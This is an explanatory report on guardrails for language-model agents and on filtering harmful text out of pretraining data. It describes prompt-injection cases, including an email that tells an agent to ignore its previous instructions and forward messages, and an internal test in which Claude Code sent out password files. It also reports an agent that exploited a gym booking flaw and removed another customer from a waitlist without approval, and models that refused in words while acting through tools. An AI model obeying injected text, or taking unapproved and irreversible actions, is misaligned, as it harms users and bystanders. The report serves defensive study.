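# Guardrails for AI agents built on large language models trained on web text

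## What an agent is and where a guardrail can sit

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or sending an email. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back, and the model chooses again, until it finishes the task or something stops it. A guardrail is any safeguard that stops or limits harmful behaviour by an agent. Guardrails range from a filter on the model's training text to a daily limit on the bank account the agent can use.

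Companies now sell language-model agents that write software, manage files and submit expense claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that drew on feedback from more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials, defines an agent as an AI that plans, works through many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Most of the difficulty comes from this lack of oversight. An agent may make a mistaken bank transfer before anyone can stop it, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer.

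### How developers make the model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. They gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and begin pretraining. The network predicts a piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody chooses the individual facts the model learns. Predicting the next line of a virology paper takes some grasp of virology, so a model trained on many such papers may also be more useful to someone planning harm with a pathogen.

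Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets but does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. Developers then post-train the model on examples of good behaviour, reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and penalise the rest. The model learns to respond as an assistant, format its tool calls and decline some requests. Post-training mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a clever prompt or more training can often bring it out again.

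### One pass through the loop

The model only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, websites and databases in which the agent acts.

An AI office assistant might have access to a mailbox, a browser, a folder of files, a command line and a payment account. Its user types, "Pay the printing firm's invoice if it matches our order." The harness assembles the context, the text the model reads, from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the mail-search tool and a search term. The harness parses the call, checks whether the assistant has permission to search mail, runs the search and adds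 the email it finds to the context. Then it runs the model again. Over the next few rounds, the model calls tools to fetch the order from the files folder, compare the two amounts with a short command-line script, and then look up the bank details on the firm's website. It then outputs a call to transfer $1,240 to a named account. The harness may pause here for the user's approval. If the transfer goes through, the harness adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model writes a sentence of plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

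By the end, the context contains both the user's instruction and a stranger's invoice, as text of the same kind. But the model only proposes the transfer and has no direct contact with the bank, so other software can intervene before the transfer is made.

The harness also affects how capable the agent is. Liu cites an early result in which an iterative loop raised the score of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, from 48.1 to 95.1 percent on a set of coding problems. A safety test of the model alone can therefore understate what an agent built on it can do.

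### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the dangers by whether they start with the user, an outside attacker, or the model.

A user can ask an agent for something harmful. Anthropic has reported that attackers misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, gives a smaller, hypothetical example. An insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it does both, erasing the record of any break-in.

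In prompt injection, third-party text can redirect an agent even when its user wants nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email with instructions to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A new account number in a line of white text in the invoice might be enough to redirect the office assistant.

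The agent can also go wrong by itself. In August 2026 a man in Australia asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that was running Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not approved this step and that the agent could not undo it. The request was innocent and no attacker had written anything, so the only sign of trouble was in the agent's actions.

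Real cases can fall into more than one category. In February 2026, during an internal test at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker wrote the instruction, but the user entered it, and Anthropic concluded that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch. Blocking the outgoing connection or denying the agent access to the password file would have stopped the leak regardless of who wrote the prompt.

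### Places for a guardrail, from corpus to outside world

The earliest place for a guardrail is the training corpus, from which a developer can remove harmful documents. After training on that corpus, the developer can try to erase harmful knowledge from the model's weights, or leave it there and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers (models that sort text into harmful and harmless) can screen the finished model's inputs and outputs, and the provider can decide which accounts get which capabilities. The harness can treat text from strangers as data rather than instructions, and can check every tool call before running it. In the agent's environment, permissions and a sandbox (an isolated computing space) limit what the agent can reach.

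| Place | Information available there | Source of harm it addresses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | The documents; nothing about later users or tasks | Harmful requests, by withholding knowledge | Developer |
| Weights | What the model has learned, in a form that is hard to read | Harmful requests | Developer, and anyone who downloads open weights |
| Trained behaviour | The whole context at each step | All three, none of them reliably | Developer |
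| Classifiers around the model | Requests, answers, sometimes a whole session | Mainly harmful requests; some injected text | Developer or business |
| Account access | Identity of the customer and history of use | Harmful requests | Developer or business |
| Handling of untrusted text | Where each piece of text came from | Third-party text | Whoever builds the harness, usually developer or business |
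| Checks on tool calls | The tool, its arguments and earlier calls | All three | Business; users set some rules |
| Permissions and sandbox | The file, program or network address in question; usually not the purpose | All three, by capping the damage | Business or user |

A corpus filter is applied before anyone makes a request, so it cannot treat the vaccine researcher differently from the poisoner. A sandbox restricts actions as the agent attempts them, but without information about the motives behind them. Anthropic also distinguishes safeguards in the model, which shape what an agent tends to do, from limits in the environment, which fix what it can do. For example, if the office assistant has no password for the payroll system, it cannot reveal one, however the request is worded.

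The last column of the table changes when a developer releases open weights. Whoever downloads the model also builds or chooses the harness, so that person controls the account checks, classifiers and permissions, and can undo refusals with further training. This is why the *Singapore Consensus* calls filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

Governments put much of the responsibility for a business's agents on the business. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, under the framework that Singapore launched in January 2026, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define the points at which a human must approve. The framework also leaves some responsibility with end users, who do have some control. In Anthropic's apps, for example, they can set an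 action to run always, only with approval, or never.

No single place in the table covers everything, so developers combine several. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls this defence-in-depth and illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

### Why checking the conversation is not enough

A chatbot safeguard can check the user's message and the model's reply, and many commercial guardrails still work this way. In the invoice example, such a filter would check the user's one-line request and the final sentence reporting the payment. Both would look harmless even if the money had gone to a thief instead of the printing firm.

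Applying the same filter to the steps in between helps less than one might expect, because an action can be harmful without containing harmful language. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes software for checking tool calls, uses Llama Guard, Meta's family of text classifiers, as an example. Such a classifier classifies a command to delete every file on a disk based on the surrounding text, without accounting for the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

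EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, was similar. A crafted email got past Microsoft's injection filter, and the assistant then put sensitive data in the web address of an image, which other software fetched automatically. *AI Agent Security in 2026*, an engineer's guide to such incidents, notes that each step looked legitimate on its own.

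In experiments reported in *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that a model sometimes refused a harmful request in its text while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. Someone reading only the replies would have counted these cases as successful refusals.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap across five open-weight models. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, posing each underlying request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus extra pressure. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required approval or asked for protected records. Without the extra pressure, models with tools made unsafe calls on between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests they had refused in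 chat. Command R's figure is low partly because it used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the standing instructions cut the gap from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

Some of the gap between the tool and chat results may come from wording, because the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Faulty scoring explains little of the gap, since the rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs. The models are small or middling by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest agents. The reason for testing actions directly still applies to those agents, because a chat test never gives the model a chance to make a tool call.

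### Counting a guardrail's errors

A guardrail that judges text or actions produces a false positive when it flags something harmless and a false negative when it lets something harmful through. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags.

Claude Code has a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's commands. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of overeager ones, which go beyond what the user wanted. Suppose an office's agents issue 10,000 commands, of which 100 are overeager (an invented figure). The classifier catches 83 of the 100, so its recall is 83 percent. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,900 harmless commands. Of the 123 blocked commands, 83 were overeager, so its precision is 83/123, or 67 percent.

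Now suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 commands are overeager. The same classifier, with recall still at 83 percent, catches about 8 of them and still blocks about 40 good commands, so precision falls to roughly one in six. Even a good classifier has low precision when harms are rare, and people who mostly see false alarms stop reading them. Long tasks also make a wrongful block more likely. If errors are independent, an agent that issues 100 harmless commands has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

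Developers can trade one kind of error for the other by making the classifier stricter or more lenient. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies a classical result from statistics to show that, for any given rate of misses, the information available about a proposed action sets a minimum rate of false blocks. No rule or combination of rules using the same information can go below that minimum. Only better information can lower it, which is one reason the second column of the table matters. Some rules avoid the problem because they need no judgement. For example, ordinary code can add up the day's transfers and enforce a cap exactly, whereas deciding whether an email contains private personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes.

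Ray adds a complication specific to agents. A blocked agent may try another approach, so the guardrail changes the actions it has to evaluate. Error rates measured on recorded runs without the guardrail may therefore not predict how the agent will behave with it, so developers have to test the two together.

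## Harmful text in web-scale training data, and why filters miss it

To keep harmful text out of a model, developers first have to find it among billions of web pages. Many of those pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit builds by automatically copying the web. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). Developers often start instead from a cleaned version of the archive, such as the popular C4 and FineWeb datasets.

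### How much harmful text there is

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sampled a million pages from each of the three collections and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a detailed prompt, to label each page toxic, topical or safe. A page counted as toxic if it promoted a harm or explained how to commit it. It counted as topical if it discussed a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders does. All other pages were labelled safe.

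| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic, any kind | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, any kind | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

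Sexual content makes up a smaller share of FineWeb than of the raw archive, but every other kind of toxic page makes up a larger share. These shares can rise even when cleaning reduces the number of harmful pages, because cleaning also reduces the total. Quality filters discard many shopping sites, so pages about news, health and society make up more of what remains, and harmful pages on those subjects probably do too.

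Compared with two experts' hand labels on 491 test pages, GPT-4o's labels for toxic pages had a precision of 87 percent and a recall of 79 percent. It did worse on hate and violence (73 percent precision and 61 percent recall), partly because it confused pages that report a hateful statement with pages that endorse one. The test set deliberately included a high share of harmful and borderline pages, so the error rates on ordinary pages may differ.

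The definition of harmful text affects estimates even more. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luccioni and Viviano, which found hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times the figure in the table. That study relied partly on keywords, which do not separate hateful pages from pages about hatred. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than "a few percent."

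### Why keyword filters leave so much behind

The original C4 pipeline discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Small developers still use such lists. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model for phones whose training data was filtered with rules and word lists against profanity, and with a blocklist of web addresses known for pornography, phishing or fake news. Such filters are popular because matching strings takes very little compute, even over billions of pages.

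A word list works fairly well on pornography, which has a distinctive vocabulary, but much less well on the other harms in the table. In Mendu and colleagues' sample, 91 percent of the toxic self-harm content concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. A page that encourages starvation can use the same words as a clinic's page on anorexia. Most of the toxic content on illegal activities concerned smuggling or hacking, which people can write about without swearing.

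Word blocklists also remove good text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the 22 sources in the Pile, a public training corpus. The books contained the most profanity and sexual content, but they were also among the best-written documents. A developer who blocked every book containing an obscenity would lose a lot of good prose.

Classifiers can use context that word lists ignore, but they also miss some harmful text. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, was trained on online forum comments. It detected only 51 percent of the toxic pages in the test set from *Towards Safer Pretraining*. Mendu and colleagues therefore trained HarmFormer, a small classifier that reads longer stretches of text and needs little enough compute to run over a large corpus. Its recall was 81 percent overall but only 44 percent for hate and violence.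 These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so they don't count mistakes that HarmFormer copied from GPT-4o.

### Offensive text and dangerous knowledge

A careful reader can usually recognise racial abuse, pornography or a page that glorifies suicide because the text is openly offensive, and better classifiers should find more of it. Dangerous knowledge is harder to filter because the same page can have both good and bad uses. A paper on how a virus enters human cells may help one reader design a vaccine and another plan an attack. Readers can likewise use a write-up of a software flaw to patch the flaw or to exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this overlap between offensive and defensive security among the unsolved problems of filtering.

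Dangerous knowledge also appears in the text that developers value most. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model whose training mixture was 59 percent code and scientific or mathematical text. Reflection trained the model on that material more than twice on average. It calculated that a standard set of web filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of its technical web text, so it built separate pipelines to keep that text. A filter against dangerous knowledge would have to remove some of this technical material.

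Developers also can't simply drop the obvious sources. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one group of sources missing each time. Performance on academic questions rose by 2.2 percent without the academic papers and fell by 5.9 percent without Common Crawl. This is probably because ordinary web pages already cover much of what the papers contain, rather than because Common Crawl was about twice as large as the academic portion. Specialist sources mattered more in biomedicine, where removing PubMed, the medical research archive, lowered performance by 5.8 percent and removing Common Crawl lowered it by 4.6 percent. Even there, a filter that ignores the general web would miss a great deal.

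### The arithmetic of filtering rare documents

Toxic pages make up a few percent of the web. Seriously dangerous documents are presumably much rarer, which makes them hard to remove without also losing many harmless ones. As an illustration, if a corpus of one billion documents contains 10,000 dangerous ones (1 in 100,000), a filter with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would catch 9,500 of them and miss 500, while also removing about 10 million harmless documents.

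The filter removes 9,500 dangerous documents and misses 500. It also removes 1 percent of the 999,990,000 harmless documents, which is about 10 million, or more than a thousand for each dangerous document removed.

When a filter removes 1 percent of a corpus, the loss falls mostly on documents that resemble the dangerous ones, such as papers on toxins or tutorials on network security. A developer could therefore lose a large part of a useful field, whereas the same loss spread evenly across the corpus would be tolerable.

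A second filter changes the result. Suppose it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Rule | Harmless documents removed | Dangerous documents left |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 million | 500 |
| Remove a document only if both filters flag it | 100,000 | 975 |
| The same, with a looser first filter (99% recall, 5% false positives) | 500,000 | 595 |
| Remove a document if either filter flags it | 19.9 million | 25 |

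Requiring both flags cuts the loss of harmless text a hundredfold but nearly doubles the number of dangerous documents that get through. It also limits computation, because the second filter only processes the 10 million documents that the first one flagged. The developer can therefore use a larger and slower model for that 1 percent of the corpus. Loosening the first filter reduces the number of missed dangerous documents from 975 to 595 but sends 50 million documents to the second.

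A developer who cares most about recall can remove every document that has either flag. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, scoring each page with two classifiers and using whichever score rated the page less safe.

In practice, filters' errors are correlated. If the first filter flags a harmless paper on nerve agents, the second often will too. If the second filter wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless documents it received, rather than 1 percent, the two stages would discard a million harmless documents instead of 100,000. Casper and colleagues describe a real multi-stage filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model but still removed many harmless documents.

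The effect of 500 leftover documents depends on how much a model learns from each one. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering.

Rarity also makes the problem hard to measure. At 1 in 100,000, a sample of a million pages would contain about ten dangerous documents, too few to reveal much about where the rest are. Altemir Marinas and colleagues avoided sampling by building a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Most searches take milliseconds. But people can only search for what they think of, so an index is better for checking known phrases than for discovering unfamiliar dangers.

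### Languages, labels and short passages

The measurements in *Towards Safer Pretraining* cover only English, but models learn from many languages, and a filter that works in English can fail in others. Beam's training mixture, for example, included 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of multilingual web text. That was only 5 percent of the mixture, but about fifty times as much text as one of the main studies discussed below used to train its small experimental models. What counts as offensive also varies by culture. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which could offend readers in cultures where the head is sacred.

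Even within one language, people disagree about which text to remove, and a classifier trained on their labels picks up their biases. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective API wrongly marks some neutral text as toxic and that its training data reflects the values of the people who labelled it.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit comparing the filters developers use on training text with the classifiers they place around finished models. The training filters kept an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two of the three classifiers flagged as unsafe. All four training filters also kept an example of racialised sexual text that the same two classifiers flagged. The human annotators did not agree on a remedy, and stricter settings would not settle their disagreement. Some objected to particular removals because a model might lose health information or political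 viewpoints.

Most filters keep or discard whole documents, although a model can learn from a few words inside one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which picked up some basic French from training on English pages, some of which quoted a phrase or two of French. A dangerous method could survive filtering in the same way, as a paragraph in a long and otherwise harmless page. A document filter can remove that paragraph only by discarding the whole page.

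Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The developer can then hide the marked words and keep the rest of the page. The method depends on accurate labels for single words, which are harder to obtain than labels for documents.

### Whether a model needs bad text to handle it well

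Some researchers doubt that even a perfect filter would make a model safer, because they think a model has to learn what abuse looks like before it can avoid it.

In an early study, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 with more or less toxic text removed. Heavier filtering produced models that generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of the corpus, and performance on question answering fell by 2.7 percent on average. Having less text may explain part of that drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because a quality filter that removed 54 percent of the same corpus slightly improved the average score.

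Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested adding toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of their two tests.

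| Treatment after pretraining | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data was 4chan text, and larger shares reduced the benefit.

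Li and colleagues explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap. A rare concept overlaps heavily with others, so steering the model away from it disturbs them too. More toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct pattern, which steering can target with less damage. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without steering, and then the 4chan text has only made the model worse.

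Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, a harmless step that often weakens refusals. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost all harmful requests, so the experiment mainly tests how well refusals survive further training. Afterward, attacks succeeded 38.8 percent of the time against the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8 percent against the one trained only on the safest pages. Rewriting the mildly and moderately unsafe pages in an educational tone, rather than removing them, brought the rate down to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals and moral explanations lowered it further, to 20 percent.

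*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. The paper still describes filtering as useful for dangerous technical subjects.

Rathi and Radford tested filtering with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a harmful subject. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Filtering made refusal easier to teach. The model trained with medical words hidden refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

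The results depended heavily on how the filtering was done. Another model could read the medical words but did not learn to predict them, and it refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. A model trained with whole medical documents removed did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as health questions. Filters usually remove whole documents, so this result is a warning for developers, even though the main result favours filtering.

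Rathi and Radford argue that their finding is compatible with the work on toxicity. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, so a model trained on clean text has learned the words but lacks examples of their abusive use. A question about a removed subject, by contrast, contains words the model has hardly trained on, and unfamiliar words are easy to tell from familiar ones.

Their other tests fit this account. The filtered models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as the unfiltered model's, but separated neurology from infectious disease poorly. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions on neurology while refusing those on infectious disease.

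This explanation is plausible, and it matches the pattern Casper and colleagues describe, in which filtering works for whole fields of science but does poorly against toxicity. It also suggests that developers should keep some offensive text, ideally with context, and remove dangerous knowledge as precisely as possible. But all the models in the three disputed experiments on toxicity and the one on medicine had between 1 and 1.8 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion.

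### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check what a company filtered. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known language models released up to early 2023 and found documented toxicity filters for only four.

Reflection AI discloses more than many developers. In its report on Beam, the company says it filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, scrubbed sensitive personal data and removed duplicates to reduce memorisation. It left detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. This implies that Beam's safety filtering mainly dealt with offensive and private text, and that the company had not yet specifically removed weapons knowledge. The company measures the effect of its quality filters in detail but does not report how much text the safety filters removed or their error rates.

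Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found one implementation of data filtering ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They contrast this result with successful experiments elsewhere and suggest that the details of a filter may determine whether it works. Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power that took, which makes it hard to tell whether a filter failed because the idea was bad or because it was badly implemented.

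Maini and colleagues propose a standard "data safety report card" for training corpora. It would give the share of text at each level of risk and the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. A developer could publish these figures without releasing the corpus. The phrase counts would be more informative about offensive text than about dangerous knowledge, which shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary science.

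## Training a model on filtered text

To measure a filter's effect, researchers train two models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus after filtering, and give both the same tests. Few groups publish such comparisons, because pretraining is expensive. To study filtering safely, some researchers use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but closely related to knowledge that would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Others filter out a benign subject instead, such as medicine.

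### A small cut from a low starting point

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. They first compared six ways to identify this text. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document used words from a list of sensitive terms. Another compared an ordinary language model with one specialised in harmful text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better. The method that needed the most compute had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against a written description of the forbidden material. Another method used less compute by fine-tuning a small language model on labelled examples instead.

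The team had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so it used Claude to write some. Answers to WMDP questions served as the harmful documents, and answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as the harmless ones. The team scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Sonnet cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so the small model scanned it, either alone or with a second check.

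This ranking did not hold when models were pretrained on real documents. When Sonnet served as the second check, the models did slightly better on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Requiring two flags lets more harmful documents through, but that alone should not raise a score above the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pages differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had done well. Some of the rise may also be noise, since all the scores were low. Either way, a high F1 on synthetic documents is weak evidence that a filter will work on a real corpus.

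With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the CBRN questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gets 25 percent, so the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. This is the 33 percent relative cut given as the headline figure.

However, the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 33.7 percent means that it knows about 12 answers in 100, and 30.8 percent means about 8. So the filter removed knowledge of roughly four answers in 100 from a model that would already have been little use to someone making a weapon. If the published margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the data fit a relative reduction of anywhere from about 22 to 44 percent.

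Filtering did not significantly lower scores on the other tests, which covered prose, code, general knowledge and natural science, although the mathematics results were noisy. The team drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents and a shortage of text cannot explain the difference between them. Overly strict filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

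### Removing biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) reports a more open experiment by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and published the models, the filter's design and the amount of text it removed. They targeted biology that could help someone build a biological weapon, and used the biology part of WMDP to measure the models' knowledge of it.

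Their filter has two steps. The first uses only string matching, and flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the work. The team compiled it by having a language model pick out distinctive terms from scientific papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as close to dangerous knowledge. Almost 92 percent of the pretraining documents pass the first step. The rest go to ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because the labelled papers were all academic, the team also had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms.

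The strong version of the filter leaves out ModernBERT and discards every document the keyword list flags. That is 8.42 percent of the pretraining corpus, or over 33 million of its more than 400 million documents. Most of these were probably harmless. When the team ran ModernBERT with an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it removed only 0.94 percent of the corpus, so it rated just one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely dangerous than not. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they considered it worse to miss a dangerous document than to lose a harmless one.

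The version of the pipeline that used the most compute, with both steps applied throughout, added only 0.83 percent to the compute needed for training. About two-thirds of that went to preparing training examples for the classifier. That amount does not grow with the size of the model, so the percentage should be lower for larger models.

A test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so the team dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version of the test, which scores the model on the probability it assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both versions.

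The models first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The filter could differ between the two stages.

| Filter on web text | Filter on final stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, answers scored separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
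| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version of the test, which did not show the answer options, filtering reduced the models to guessing. When the options were shown, the models still scored 9 to 10 points above chance, though filtering had cut that margin by 42 to 50 percent. Part of the remaining margin probably came from skill at taking tests. Attacks that tampered with the models' internal activity raised scores only when the options were visible, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacked models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

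Filtering with the keyword list alone slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. When the classifier was used in the final stage, the score was 44.8 percent. In that stage, the team had replaced the discarded documents with ones that the keyword list flagged but the classifier cleared, so the training text still included plenty of science. EleutherAI found it surprising that removing around a tenth of the training text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That conclusion holds for these benchmarks, but a working virologist might notice gaps that a general exam does not test.

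The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. They had Claude rewrite the labelled papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the final training stage. This often raised scores on the dangerous-biology questions. The false papers were still full of biological vocabulary, which may have been enough to improve the model's guesses.

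The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original WMDP biology test. None had learned to hold a conversation or use tools. The experiment shows that filtering can stop a small model from acquiring a body of facts, but not that it can stop a capable agent from helping with an attack.

### Filtering words instead of documents

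*Deep Ignorance* used a keyword list to discard whole documents that contained two suspicious terms. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens in medical text, and they compared two ways of doing it. Removal hides the tokens marked for filtering from the model. Loss masking leaves them in the text but stops the model from learning to predict them, which keeps the surrounding sentence readable, though the model may still learn something about the marked tokens from seeing them in use.

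Labelling individual words by hand would take too long, so Rathi and Radford looked at which internal features of an existing language model responded to each word, and marked the words that strongly activated several features related to medicine. They then trained a classifier on these labels that was small enough to run over the whole corpus. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages. A classifier for whole documents scored higher on its own task, at 0.94, but for the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained on token-filtered text kept more knowledge of related biology than models trained on document-filtered text.

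The researchers measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning the filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times.

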